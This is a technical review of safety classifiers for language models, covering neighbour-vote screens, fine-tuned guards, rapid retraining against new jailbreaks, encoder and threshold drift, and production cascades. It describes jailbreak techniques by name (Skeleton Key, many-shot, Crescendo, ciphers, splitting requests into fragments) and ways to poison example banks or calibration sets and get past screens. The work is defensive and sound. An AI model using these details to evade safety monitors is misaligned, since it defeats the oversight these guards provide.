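Before releasing a new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one on live traffic, recording its scores without letting it block anything, and read the prompts on which the two disagree. Each saved version should include the threshold and, for a neighbour screen, the encoder, because restoring an old bank with the new threshold would produce an untested combination.

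### How long the computation takes

Abdelfattah and colleagues built kNNGuard's recommended bank of 100 prompts in 7.95 seconds. A bank of 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, while LoRA fine-tuning of the same base model took 6.97 hours.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + s × BA, where A and B are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have only 65,536 weights.

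If the training run used the same 13,854 prompts, as the comparison implies, building the bank was about 61 times faster than fine-tuning the guard. The ratio of 6.97 hours to 7.95 seconds is more than 3,000, but it compares fine-tuning on the full set with building a bank from only 100 prompts. Fine-tuning took 1.8 seconds per prompt on average, so 100 prompts would take about three minutes at the same rate. The smaller bank is still an advantage if it matches the accuracy of a guard trained on the full set, but the timings don't measure accuracy.

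Building the large bank took 0.03 seconds per prompt, so adding the 20 or so examples needed for a typical correction would take less than a second, not counting the time to load the model. Labelling them takes far longer. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each prompt, labelling 100 prompts takes 50 minutes and labelling 13,854 takes 115 hours.

An engineer can also update a trained guard much faster than in the seven-hour run by training it only on the new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a guard that adapts after release, reports LoRA training times of 0.60 seconds per example for its own model, 1.06 for a Llama Guard with one billion weights and 2.04 for one with eight billion. At these rates, training on 1,000 examples takes between 10 and 34 minutes.

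This shortcut risks making the guard forget what it learned earlier. AdaptiveGuard compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on ten attacks. Both reached a median defence success rate of 100 per cent, but full fine-tuning had a lower median F1, at 80 per cent. The paper concludes that LoRA preserves more of what the guard had already learned.

### What Rapid Response measured

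*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., November 2024) tests how well a defence can adapt to an attack after seeing only a few examples of it. Its models are now old, but few other experiments compare a trained guard with an embedding classifier after both have had the same update.

The researchers used six attack strategies. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request with a language model, and ReNeLLM hides the request in a text or program for the target model to complete. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to give a warning instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, Crescendo leads up to the request over several messages, and Cipher encodes the request. The researchers also made an altered version of each strategy, for example with a different code or type of text to complete.

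The researchers ran the attacks against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2. The attacks that the defences could learn from came from one set of 100 harmful requests. The researchers used a second set to test the observed form of each attack and a third to test the altered form. To measure wrongful refusals, they used harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

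For every strategy, a Llama model with 70 billion weights generated 1,000 variants by copying the style of an observed attack for other harmful requests. The researchers then tried five defences:

- fine-tuning the guard with LoRA on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless queries
- training a logistic regression on prompt embeddings
- showing the guard the five most similar attacks or variants along with each prompt
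- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- adding a safety reminder to the end of each prompt.

With one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on the observed forms and 93.6 per cent on the altered ones. An attack that used to work half the time would then work 0.2 per cent of the time in its observed form and 3.2 per cent in its altered form. But the guard learned from about 5,000 or 6,000 attacks and variants, not just six prompts.

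The embedding classifier also reduced attacks, but it lost more of its effect than the fine-tuned guard did when the attacks were altered, perhaps partly because of its encoder. Peng and colleagues used the same small encoder as kNNGuard, and Ronchetti found that this encoder drops everything after 256 tokens. If they kept that limit, the classifier judged many-shot prompts only by their opening.

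This classifier was a logistic regression. Peng and colleagues didn't test a neighbour vote on the same embeddings, so their result doesn't show whether a neighbour screen adapts worse than a trained guard. A vote might follow the stored variants more closely than the regression, or it might fail completely on an altered form with no stored example nearby.

The guard that received five similar attacks with each prompt was more robust to altered attacks than the embedding classifier, although it retrieved those five with the same encoder. Unlike a nearest-neighbour vote, the guard could compare the texts themselves and draw on its safety training. Its bank held only attacks and their variants, so it received five attacks even when the prompt was harmless.

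All five defences increased refusals of harmless queries, and the fine-tuned guard increased them least. But the comparison favoured the guard because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before training. They also trained the defences on harmless WildChat queries. WildChat's creators had filtered out inappropriate content, so the collection probably contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

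Generated variants cut the fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate over observed and altered forms from 12 per cent with no variants to about 1.3 per cent with the full number. For the embedding classifier and the text patterns, the rate roughly halved. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating the observed attacks when they had fewer variants, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training.

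A better generator helped less consistently. Going from the weakest model to the strongest reduced the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40 per cent, but the improvement was uneven, and the other defences gained little. Many variants also failed to follow the strategy or to ask clearly for the intended harm. A large training set can dilute such errors, but in a bank, a harmless variant labelled harmful can decide the vote for nearby prompts.

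Rapid Response works only after someone has noticed an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can detect harmful answers after sending them, and caution that detecting them this late may not be enough if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### How quickly a fixed detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors perform as attacks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

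They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this reduced the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 per cent, and worked as well as having people label every earlier prompt. The false positive rate is imprecise, because 0.1 per cent of the harmless queries is fewer than 20 prompts.

Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly. For part of the dataset, Piet and colleagues drew each day's jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to their votes, so popular ones probably came back week after week with different requests inside. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. They report that self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on the wrong label.

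A neighbour screen that added its own verdicts to the bank would have the same problem. It would store a missed attack as a harmless example, which would make it more likely to pass similar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested only a trained detector, but the check they propose for new attacks would work with either design. It separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak from the request inside, combines that part with requests already known to be harmful, and tests whether the model now answers them.

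This check missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the self-trained detector. However, it found some machine-generated attacks that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to label training data by itself.

### A guard retrained in production

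Sangfor deployed the first version of the guard that Ming and colleagues describe on 30 March 2026. By June it had been retrained six times, three times for new jailbreak styles (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation) and three times for harmful subjects it had not learned (false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling).

| Stage of a round | Approximate time |
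|---|---|
| People confirm the attack and describe it | 2 hours |
| Language models generate about 4,000 examples | 5 hours |
| The system checks and selects examples | 3 hours |
| Training on eight H100 graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Corrective training, if the guard needs it | 8 hours more |

A round took 16 hours, or 24 with corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Encoding the 4,000 examples for a bank instead of training a guard would take two minutes at kNNGuard's rate of 0.03 seconds each, but the round would still last about ten hours. The listed stages apparently don't include the review that Sangfor requires before a release.

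To select examples, the system runs each candidate through the current guard eight times. A candidate counts as hard if the guard makes any mistake or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps every hard example and a limited number of easy ones. It keeps easy examples at a higher rate for the label that the guard already handles better, because the guard tends to make one kind of mistake on a new threat. On role-play, for instance, the first version caught 97 per cent of attacks but blocked 67 per cent of harmless prompts.

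Easy examples were necessary. On gambling, training with only hard examples gave a false positive rate of 8.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the chosen mixture. Using all 4,000 examples gave 2.0 per cent, so selecting examples mainly reduced the amount of data.

Each round restarts from the base language model and trains on all the examples kept so far. Restarting lets the engineers discard a bad round, since none of its effects remain in the next version's weights. Training on the old examples again helps the guard keep what it learned before. This may explain why Sangfor can use full fine-tuning, the method that preserved less knowledge in the AdaptiveGuard tests. The paper's overview describes training as starting from the current guard, but its detailed method and training settings both specify the base model.

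The system releases a new version of the guard if the version's F1 is at least 95 per cent on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90 per cent, the system generates new data. In other cases it gives the guard corrective training, which puts more weight on missed attacks than on false alarms. People take over after a second failure.

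The F1 scores, in per cent, show that the guard kept most of its gains:

| Threat | Original guard | After its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

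Most of these tests used real traffic, but the one on safety advice had only 56 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm changes its false positive rate by almost 2 percentage points. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on attacks they reproduced from published research. Those sets contain no harmless prompts, so precision is always 1 and the F1 scores are higher than recall. The final F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 per cent mean the guard missed about 11 per cent of the classical-Chinese attacks, 6 per cent of the role-play attacks and 14 per cent of the mathematical ones.

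On six general safety tests, the final guard scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original. Losses were larger in some earlier rounds. The F1 on OpenAI's moderation test fell from 77.8 to 73.8 per cent in the gambling round, and the release rule couldn't detect this because it checks only the new threats. Corrective training in the role-play round also lowered the F1 on mathematical attacks, which the guard had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7 per cent.

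Another weakness of the 5-point limit is that it applies only to the drop from one version to the next, so a guard could lose a few points in every round and still pass. In these six rounds, no score fell by more than 1.5 points from its level after the threat's own round, but comparing each version with the best earlier one would be safer.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 new threats it met in two months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and then passed it to people. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and a neighbour screen that used the same models to write variants would have the same problem. Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on their data. It never adapted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous advice, because its detector of unusual prompts did not flag either.

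### Errors that build up in a bank

Each correction changes the bank, and small errors can accumulate. One common error is giving nearly identical prompts opposite labels. Suppose a new prompt is at distance 0.010 from a stored harmful example and 0.012 from its harmless near copy. With weights of 100 and 83, these two examples outweigh almost everything else, and alone they give a score of 0.55. If a small change in wording swaps the distances, the score becomes 0.45 and the verdict can change.

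To catch labelling errors, the engineer can search the bank before adding an example and ask a reviewer to look at any very close match with the opposite label. The reviewer shouldn't delete such pairs automatically, because two similar prompts with different purposes can both be labelled correctly. The engineer can also remove each stored example in turn, classify it using the rest, and review any example whose verdict differs from its label.

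Crowding happens when variants of one attack fill too much of the bank. If an engineer added all 1,000 variants of one attack to kNNGuard's 100 examples, about 95 per cent of the bank would be harmful and 91 per cent would come from that attack. Many harmless prompts would then have several of those variants among their nearest neighbours.

To measure crowding, the engineer can run the same sample of harmless prompts before and after each update and count how often each attack appears among their nearest neighbours. If one attack appears much more often than before, the engineer can keep only a few representative variants of it and test again, or add harmless examples in the same style.

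The same sample of traffic can show that a bank no longer resembles what users send. When Ronchetti compared long inputs from HaluBench with a bank of short ones, the average distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.71 to 0.87 with one language model and from 0.68 to 0.84 with the other. If the distance rose similarly in production, that would be a reason to collect new examples, even before anyone reports a wrong verdict.

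An attacker might also plant a wrongly labelled example in the bank, through a form for reporting errors or through logged prompts that the operator reuses. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1 per cent of the training samples in a Rapid Response system produced false positive rates of up to 100 per cent and miss rates of up to 96 per cent. Those attacks were on trained classifiers, so the figures don't apply to a neighbour vote.

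The operator should record where each example came from and have a second person review any that outsiders could have influenced. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each round partly to make the system harder to poison. In a neighbour screen, the operator can also use the logs to find examples that affect unusually many verdicts, and a minimum distance in the weight formula limits the weight of any single example.

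An operator who finds a planted example can remove its effect completely by deleting it from a bank built on text embeddings. With a trained guard, the operator has to retrain from a version that was not trained on the example, which is another reason to restart from the base model.

### Changing the encoder

After a change of encoder, the operator must re-encode the whole bank, which takes about 50 minutes for 100,000 prompts at 0.03 seconds per prompt. The operator can do this only if they have kept the texts as well as the vectors.

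The danger is a partial or unnoticed change, such as an update to an encoder that another company hosts. Vectors from the old and new versions may have the same number of dimensions, so the search runs normally but returns meaningless neighbours. Storing the encoder's version with each vector helps to prevent this. The engineer can also re-encode a few stored prompts every day and check that their cosine similarity to the saved vectors is almost exactly 1.

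A new encoder also needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim (2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*) measured how far off an old threshold can be in a related case. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations and set each threshold to block 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with an updated version and left the classifiers and thresholds unchanged.

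The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. But AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, because the classifiers still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

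Missed harmful prompts are harder to notice than wrongly blocked harmless ones, because users don't complain about them. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the screen blocked far fewer harmless prompts, but its recall fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent.

Shire and Kim tested classifiers that stayed fitted to the old model. They didn't test a neighbour vote, which should avoid part of the problem because re-encoding the bank updates the stored vectors.

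To restore the target false positive rate, the operator scores a retained set of harmless prompts with the new encoder and resets the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1 per cent, the new threshold is about the tenth highest score. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this procedure in detail, it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels.

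The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1 per cent of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the repaired screen caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts. Ten planted prompts were enough to fill the top ten places and push the threshold above almost every attack. A person should read the highest-scoring stored prompts before the operator accepts a new threshold.

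## Using both: guards that retrieve examples, and cascades

An operator can combine a bank of examples with a trained guard in two ways. The first is to show the guard the nearest examples with each prompt, which makes it easier to update, though it still has to run on every prompt. The second is a cascade, in which a neighbour vote screens prompts first so the guard runs on only some of them. This reduces computation, but a new attack may still require retraining the guard.

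### Class-RAG

Chen and colleagues built Class-RAG at Meta in 2024. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters receives the two safe and two unsafe examples nearest to the prompt, with their labels and short explanations, followed by the prompt itself. Its first output token is the verdict, and the probability of "unsafe" is the score.

During training, the model also learned to give its verdict first and then write which examples it had used and why. The operator can therefore save time by stopping it after the one-token verdict, but any explanation comes too late to have influenced that verdict.

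To measure what retrieval adds, Chen and colleagues trained the same base model without it and compared the two on CoPro, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe rewritten versions of them. On plain prompts, both models had an AUPRC of 1.000, so there was no room for improvement. The researchers then disguised the prompts in eight ways, such as typing errors and look-alike characters. These are some of the AUPRCs on two test sets, the second of which was meant to differ more from the training data:

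| Prompts | First set, no retrieval | First set, Class-RAG | Second set, no retrieval | Second set, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Average, plain and disguised | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

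On the second set, the average gain almost disappeared, and retrieval made the guard worse on split and merged words. The encoder matters because a disguise can also move a prompt's vector away from useful examples. In one case from the paper, when a description of a clock tower had stray spaces inside its words, the system retrieved sentences about two old men, a festival-goer and a giggling child. With a different encoder, Class-RAG averaged 0.901 on the second set, lower than the model without retrieval.

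The larger gains came from adding examples. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts for image generators with ordinary photo captions, which Chen and colleagues assumed were safe. With only CoPro examples in its bank, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 0.229 on the plain I2P++ prompts. Adding 1,691 examples raised this to 0.791 without retraining.

The added examples came from the validation parts of I2P++ and another test collection. The result shows what an operator might gain by labelling a sample of their own traffic, but gives little evidence about attacks unlike anything in the bank. I2P++ also takes its harmful and harmless texts from different sources, so the guard may have learned from the new examples to recognise photo captions.

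Examples that don't fit the prompt can make a guard perform worse. Averaged over plain and disguised I2P++ prompts, the AUPRC was 0.303 when the guard received no examples and 0.235 when it received four from the original bank. With the enlarged bank, two examples gave 0.632, four gave 0.677 and eight gave 0.721. Using more examples per prompt adds text to process on every request, whereas searching a larger bank takes little extra computation. Enlarging the bank further would probably have helped, because increasing the added examples from 850 to 1,691 still raised the average from 0.577 to 0.677.

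Chen and colleagues also tested whether the guard follows its examples when they contradict its training. They swapped every label in the bank and removed the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49 per cent of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29 per cent of the unsafe ones. In a weighted neighbour vote with a threshold of 0.5, swapping all the labels would reverse every verdict, because a score of s becomes 1 − s.

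The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's own safety training. That training gives the operator some protection, because an attacker who plants a harmful prompt labelled "safe" will rarely get similar prompts through. But it may also make wrongful blocks harder to correct, since correcting one means adding an example labelled "safe".

### Later systems that retrieve

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Class-RAG with a neighbour vote that works without a guard. They work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their 50,000 training and test posts concern hostility between men and women, at four levels of risk. A trained model called NoteCap first extracts each post's topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases, and an encoder turns this summary into a vector. The system then finds the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases, and each votes only if its similarity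 to the post meets that case's own threshold. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.

The researchers then changed the policy by adding exemptions, for example for legal advice and for factual discussion of one individual. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts. For the vote, they updated the stored labels and trained nothing. These are the averages over the four risk levels:

| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
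|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote with NoteCap | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

Class-RAG's performance dropped slightly more than the fine-tuned model's, although its bank of examples can be edited. The exemptions moved posts to lower risk levels, and when Chen and colleagues swapped the labels, Class-RAG tended not to follow its examples in that direction. That could explain the drop, but Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether they gave Class-RAG the corrected labels.

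The vote's good result also depends on NoteCap, which the company trained on 100,000 annotated posts. On a balanced set of 2,000 safe and unsafe posts, the vote classified about 87 per cent correctly with NoteCap's summaries and 67 per cent with the raw text. A plain vote on sentence embeddings would probably have lost to Class-RAG here. The contents of the bank mattered about as much. When three quarters of the stored cases were near copies of other cases in a bank of the same size, the average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5 per cent.

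A guard can also retrieve passages from a written policy instead of labelled examples. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe a system of this kind for hate speech, which their company, Contextual AI, sells. A language model receives the relevant passages and decides whether a post violates them. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, it had an F1 of 0.988, compared with 0.996 for OpenAI's hate-speech filter and 0.936 for Llama Guard 3. (The published error counts add up to more than 3,728, but correcting them would hardly change the score.)

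In their more interesting tests, Willats and colleagues changed the policy. They added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters) to its list of protected identities, and wrote 1,380 new cases about these groups. Their system reached an F1 of 0.972 on these cases, while Llama Guard's hate-speech category reached 0.420. However, the researchers hadn't added the groups to Llama Guard's policy. The first Llama Guard accepted a new policy as part of its input, so a fairer test would have changed the policy for both systems.

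They then removed one group at a time from the list. The system correctly allowed between 97 and 99 per cent of the posts about the group that had lost protection. But removing furries also lowered the share of attacks on Trump voters it caught from 94.1 to 86.4 per cent, and removing homeless people lowered it to 85.0 per cent. So changing one line of a policy can alter verdicts on subjects the line doesn't mention.

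The nearest examples are not always the most useful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared three ways of choosing ten examples per label for a general model that moderates posts on the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, examples close to the average of their class worked better than those nearest to the post. *CARO* (2026) objects more broadly that a guard which reasons from retrieved cases can draw only on those in its database. Including explanations with the retrieved cases seems to help a little. Removing them lowered overall performance by 2 per cent in a test on images in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025).

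### How a cascade works

In a cascade, the cheap screen needs two thresholds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the rule for a prompt with score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, allow the prompt
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, forward it to the guard
- if s ≥ τ₂, block it.

Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones. The screen allows 30 of these, blocks 700 and forwards 270. If the guard catches 90 per cent of the 270, it blocks another 243, so the cascade's recall is 94.3 per cent. Even a perfect guard could raise this only to 97 per cent, because it never receives the 30 prompts that the screen allowed.

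Wrongful blocks add up in the same way. If the screen blocks 0.05 per cent of the 999,000 harmless prompts and forwards 15 per cent, it blocks about 500 and forwards about 150,000. A guard that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the forwarded prompts adds 1,500, for a total false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. The guard's error rate has to be measured on forwarded prompts, though, because these include many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, and the guard will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

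If the screen takes 5 milliseconds and the guard takes 255, the average delay is:

5 + 0.15 × 255 = 43.25 milliseconds

Individual delays differ widely from the average. About 85 per cent of prompts take 5 milliseconds, and the others take 260 milliseconds, slightly longer than with the guard alone. The users who wait longer are mostly those asking harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

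The 94.3 per cent figure depends on the guard doing as well on forwarded prompts as on others. Suppose the guard alone misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. If these misses are spread evenly, 27 are among the 270 forwarded prompts and 70 are among the 700 that the screen blocks by itself. The screen then blocks most of the prompts that the guard would miss, so the cascade does better than the guard alone.

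But prompts that are difficult for the screen are often difficult for the guard too. If 90 of the guard's 100 misses are among the 270 forwarded prompts, the guard catches only the other 180. Recall drops to 88 per cent, below the guard's 90 per cent on its own. This overlap is most likely when the two stages learned from the same examples or process the prompt in similar ways.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this overlap at Anthropic. They compared two guard networks of different sizes and a probe, which is a trained head on the hidden activations of the model that answers the user. All three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe's ranking of attempted jailbreaks agreed less with the larger guard's ranking than the smaller guard's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger guard's also stopped more attacks than averaging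 the two guards' scores, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test data, so the reported gains are probably a little optimistic.

Two guards from the same family can still make different mistakes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, tested the one-billion-weight and eight-billion-weight versions of Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix. The small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router that used the large guard only where it was right and the small one was wrong would reach 0.810 while sending 5.09 per cent of cases to the large guard. Nobody can build this router, because it would have to know the correct answers, but it shows how much better a combination could be than either guard alone.

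### Choosing which prompts to forward

A cascade can forward the prompts on which the screen is unsure, but Lee and colleagues got better results from a small network trained on the small guard's hidden activations to choose which cases to forward. They measured how well each method picked out the cases that the large guard would correct. The trained network's average F1 on six test sets was 0.496, compared with 0.347 for forwarding a case when the small guard's probability of harm was between about 11 and 89 per cent.

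The screen's uncertainty is a weak signal for deciding which prompts to send to the guard, for two reasons. The screen can be confident and wrong, and the guard then never sees the prompt. The guard may also be no more accurate on the prompts where the screen is unsure. The trained network instead learns directly which of the screen's mistakes the guard can correct.

But part of the gap probably comes from the fixed limits of 11 and 89 per cent. When Lee and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the small guard, the average F1 fell to 0.166. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases from most to least certain, so the drop must come from a change in how many cases fell inside the limits. Better limits might have raised the original score of 0.347. On OpenAI's moderation test, the simple rule beat the trained network by 0.417 to 0.350.

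Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a language model that classifies prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the two thresholds by calculating the error and cost of different pairs on a validation set. In their error measure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

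The probe that best suited the researchers' purposes had a test error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. A cascade that used Flash on about 8 per cent of queries did better than either alone, but the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The researchers also report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. This must refer to a different setting, because using Flash on 8 per cent of queries would cost about a twelfth as much as using it on all of them, unless the forwarded queries were unusually short.

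Forwarding more prompts eventually made the cascade worse, presumably because the language model then changed some of the probe's correct classifications to wrong ones. An operator who widens the band as a precaution may therefore use the language model more and screen prompts less accurately.

An operator can set τ₁ by measuring what share of known attacks score below it, since the cascade will miss all of those. In the example, 3 per cent of harmful prompts score below τ₁, so the cascade can catch at most 97 per cent. The operator can then use labelled harmless traffic to set τ₂ high enough that the screen alone blocks very few harmless prompts. If more prompts fall between the two thresholds than the guard can handle, the operator needs a better screen or has to accept more misses.

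Tests on known attacks overestimate how well guards detect new ones. At its ordinary threshold, the Google probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had hidden in stories, while Flash missed 21 per cent. Any of these attacks that the probe scored below τ₁ would pass without reaching Flash.

### Cascades in production

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures among the production systems described here. Its classifiers are meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they check the model's answer as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and increased the computation required by 23 per cent.

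Attackers got around the original design by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments or getting the model to answer in code words. Anthropic responded with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get around but needed 50% more compute than a later version of the original design, so the researchers turned to cascades.

In the first cascade, a small guard screened every exchange and forwarded about 10 per cent of them to a guard roughly three times its size. If the large guard uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the small guard uses about 0.33 per exchange, and the large one adds an average of only 0.10. The small guard therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the total compute, so any further large reduction had to come from a screen that used less.

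The production version replaced the small guard with a probe. It uses activations that the answering model computes anyway, so it adds almost no cost. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one misleading token wouldn't trigger it. When the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines both:

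final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

This cascade never blocks on the probe's score alone. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the forwarded exchanges.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last column counts serious breaches per thousand attempts by people paid to attack the system:

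| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of traffic refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two guards | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade of probe and guard | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The cascade uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since an updated guard without any cascade already used only a third as much. The refusal rate is far below the original system's 0.38 per cent, but slightly above that of the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the refusal rate isn't a false positive rate.

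The evidence on breaches is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers found one serious breach of the production system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about two, so the difference could easily be chance. The results do suggest that the production system, which needs less compute, is not much weaker, and nobody in the test found a single method that worked on all eight target questions.

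According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about a high-risk subject such as biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute judges whether the content is harmful. The first check is easier because it doesn't have to recognise intent, but it forwards every harmless biology question. A request that hides its subject could get past it.

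None of these production cascades uses a neighbour vote, although kNNGuard did best at identifying a prompt's subject. A vote could screen prompts and forward any whose neighbours are mostly about poisons, however those neighbours are labelled. It could also block near copies of confirmed attacks without forwarding them, and the operator could add a new attack to its bank the same day.

A guard that runs after a nearest-neighbour vote could use the neighbours already found as its examples, which would save a second search. But both stages would then depend on the same encoder and the same bank of prompts. If the encoder places a disguised attack among harmless prompts, the vote will give it a low score, and those prompts may also mislead the guard. The guard would be less likely to repeat the screen's mistakes if it received only the prompt being screened, or examples found with a different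 encoder.
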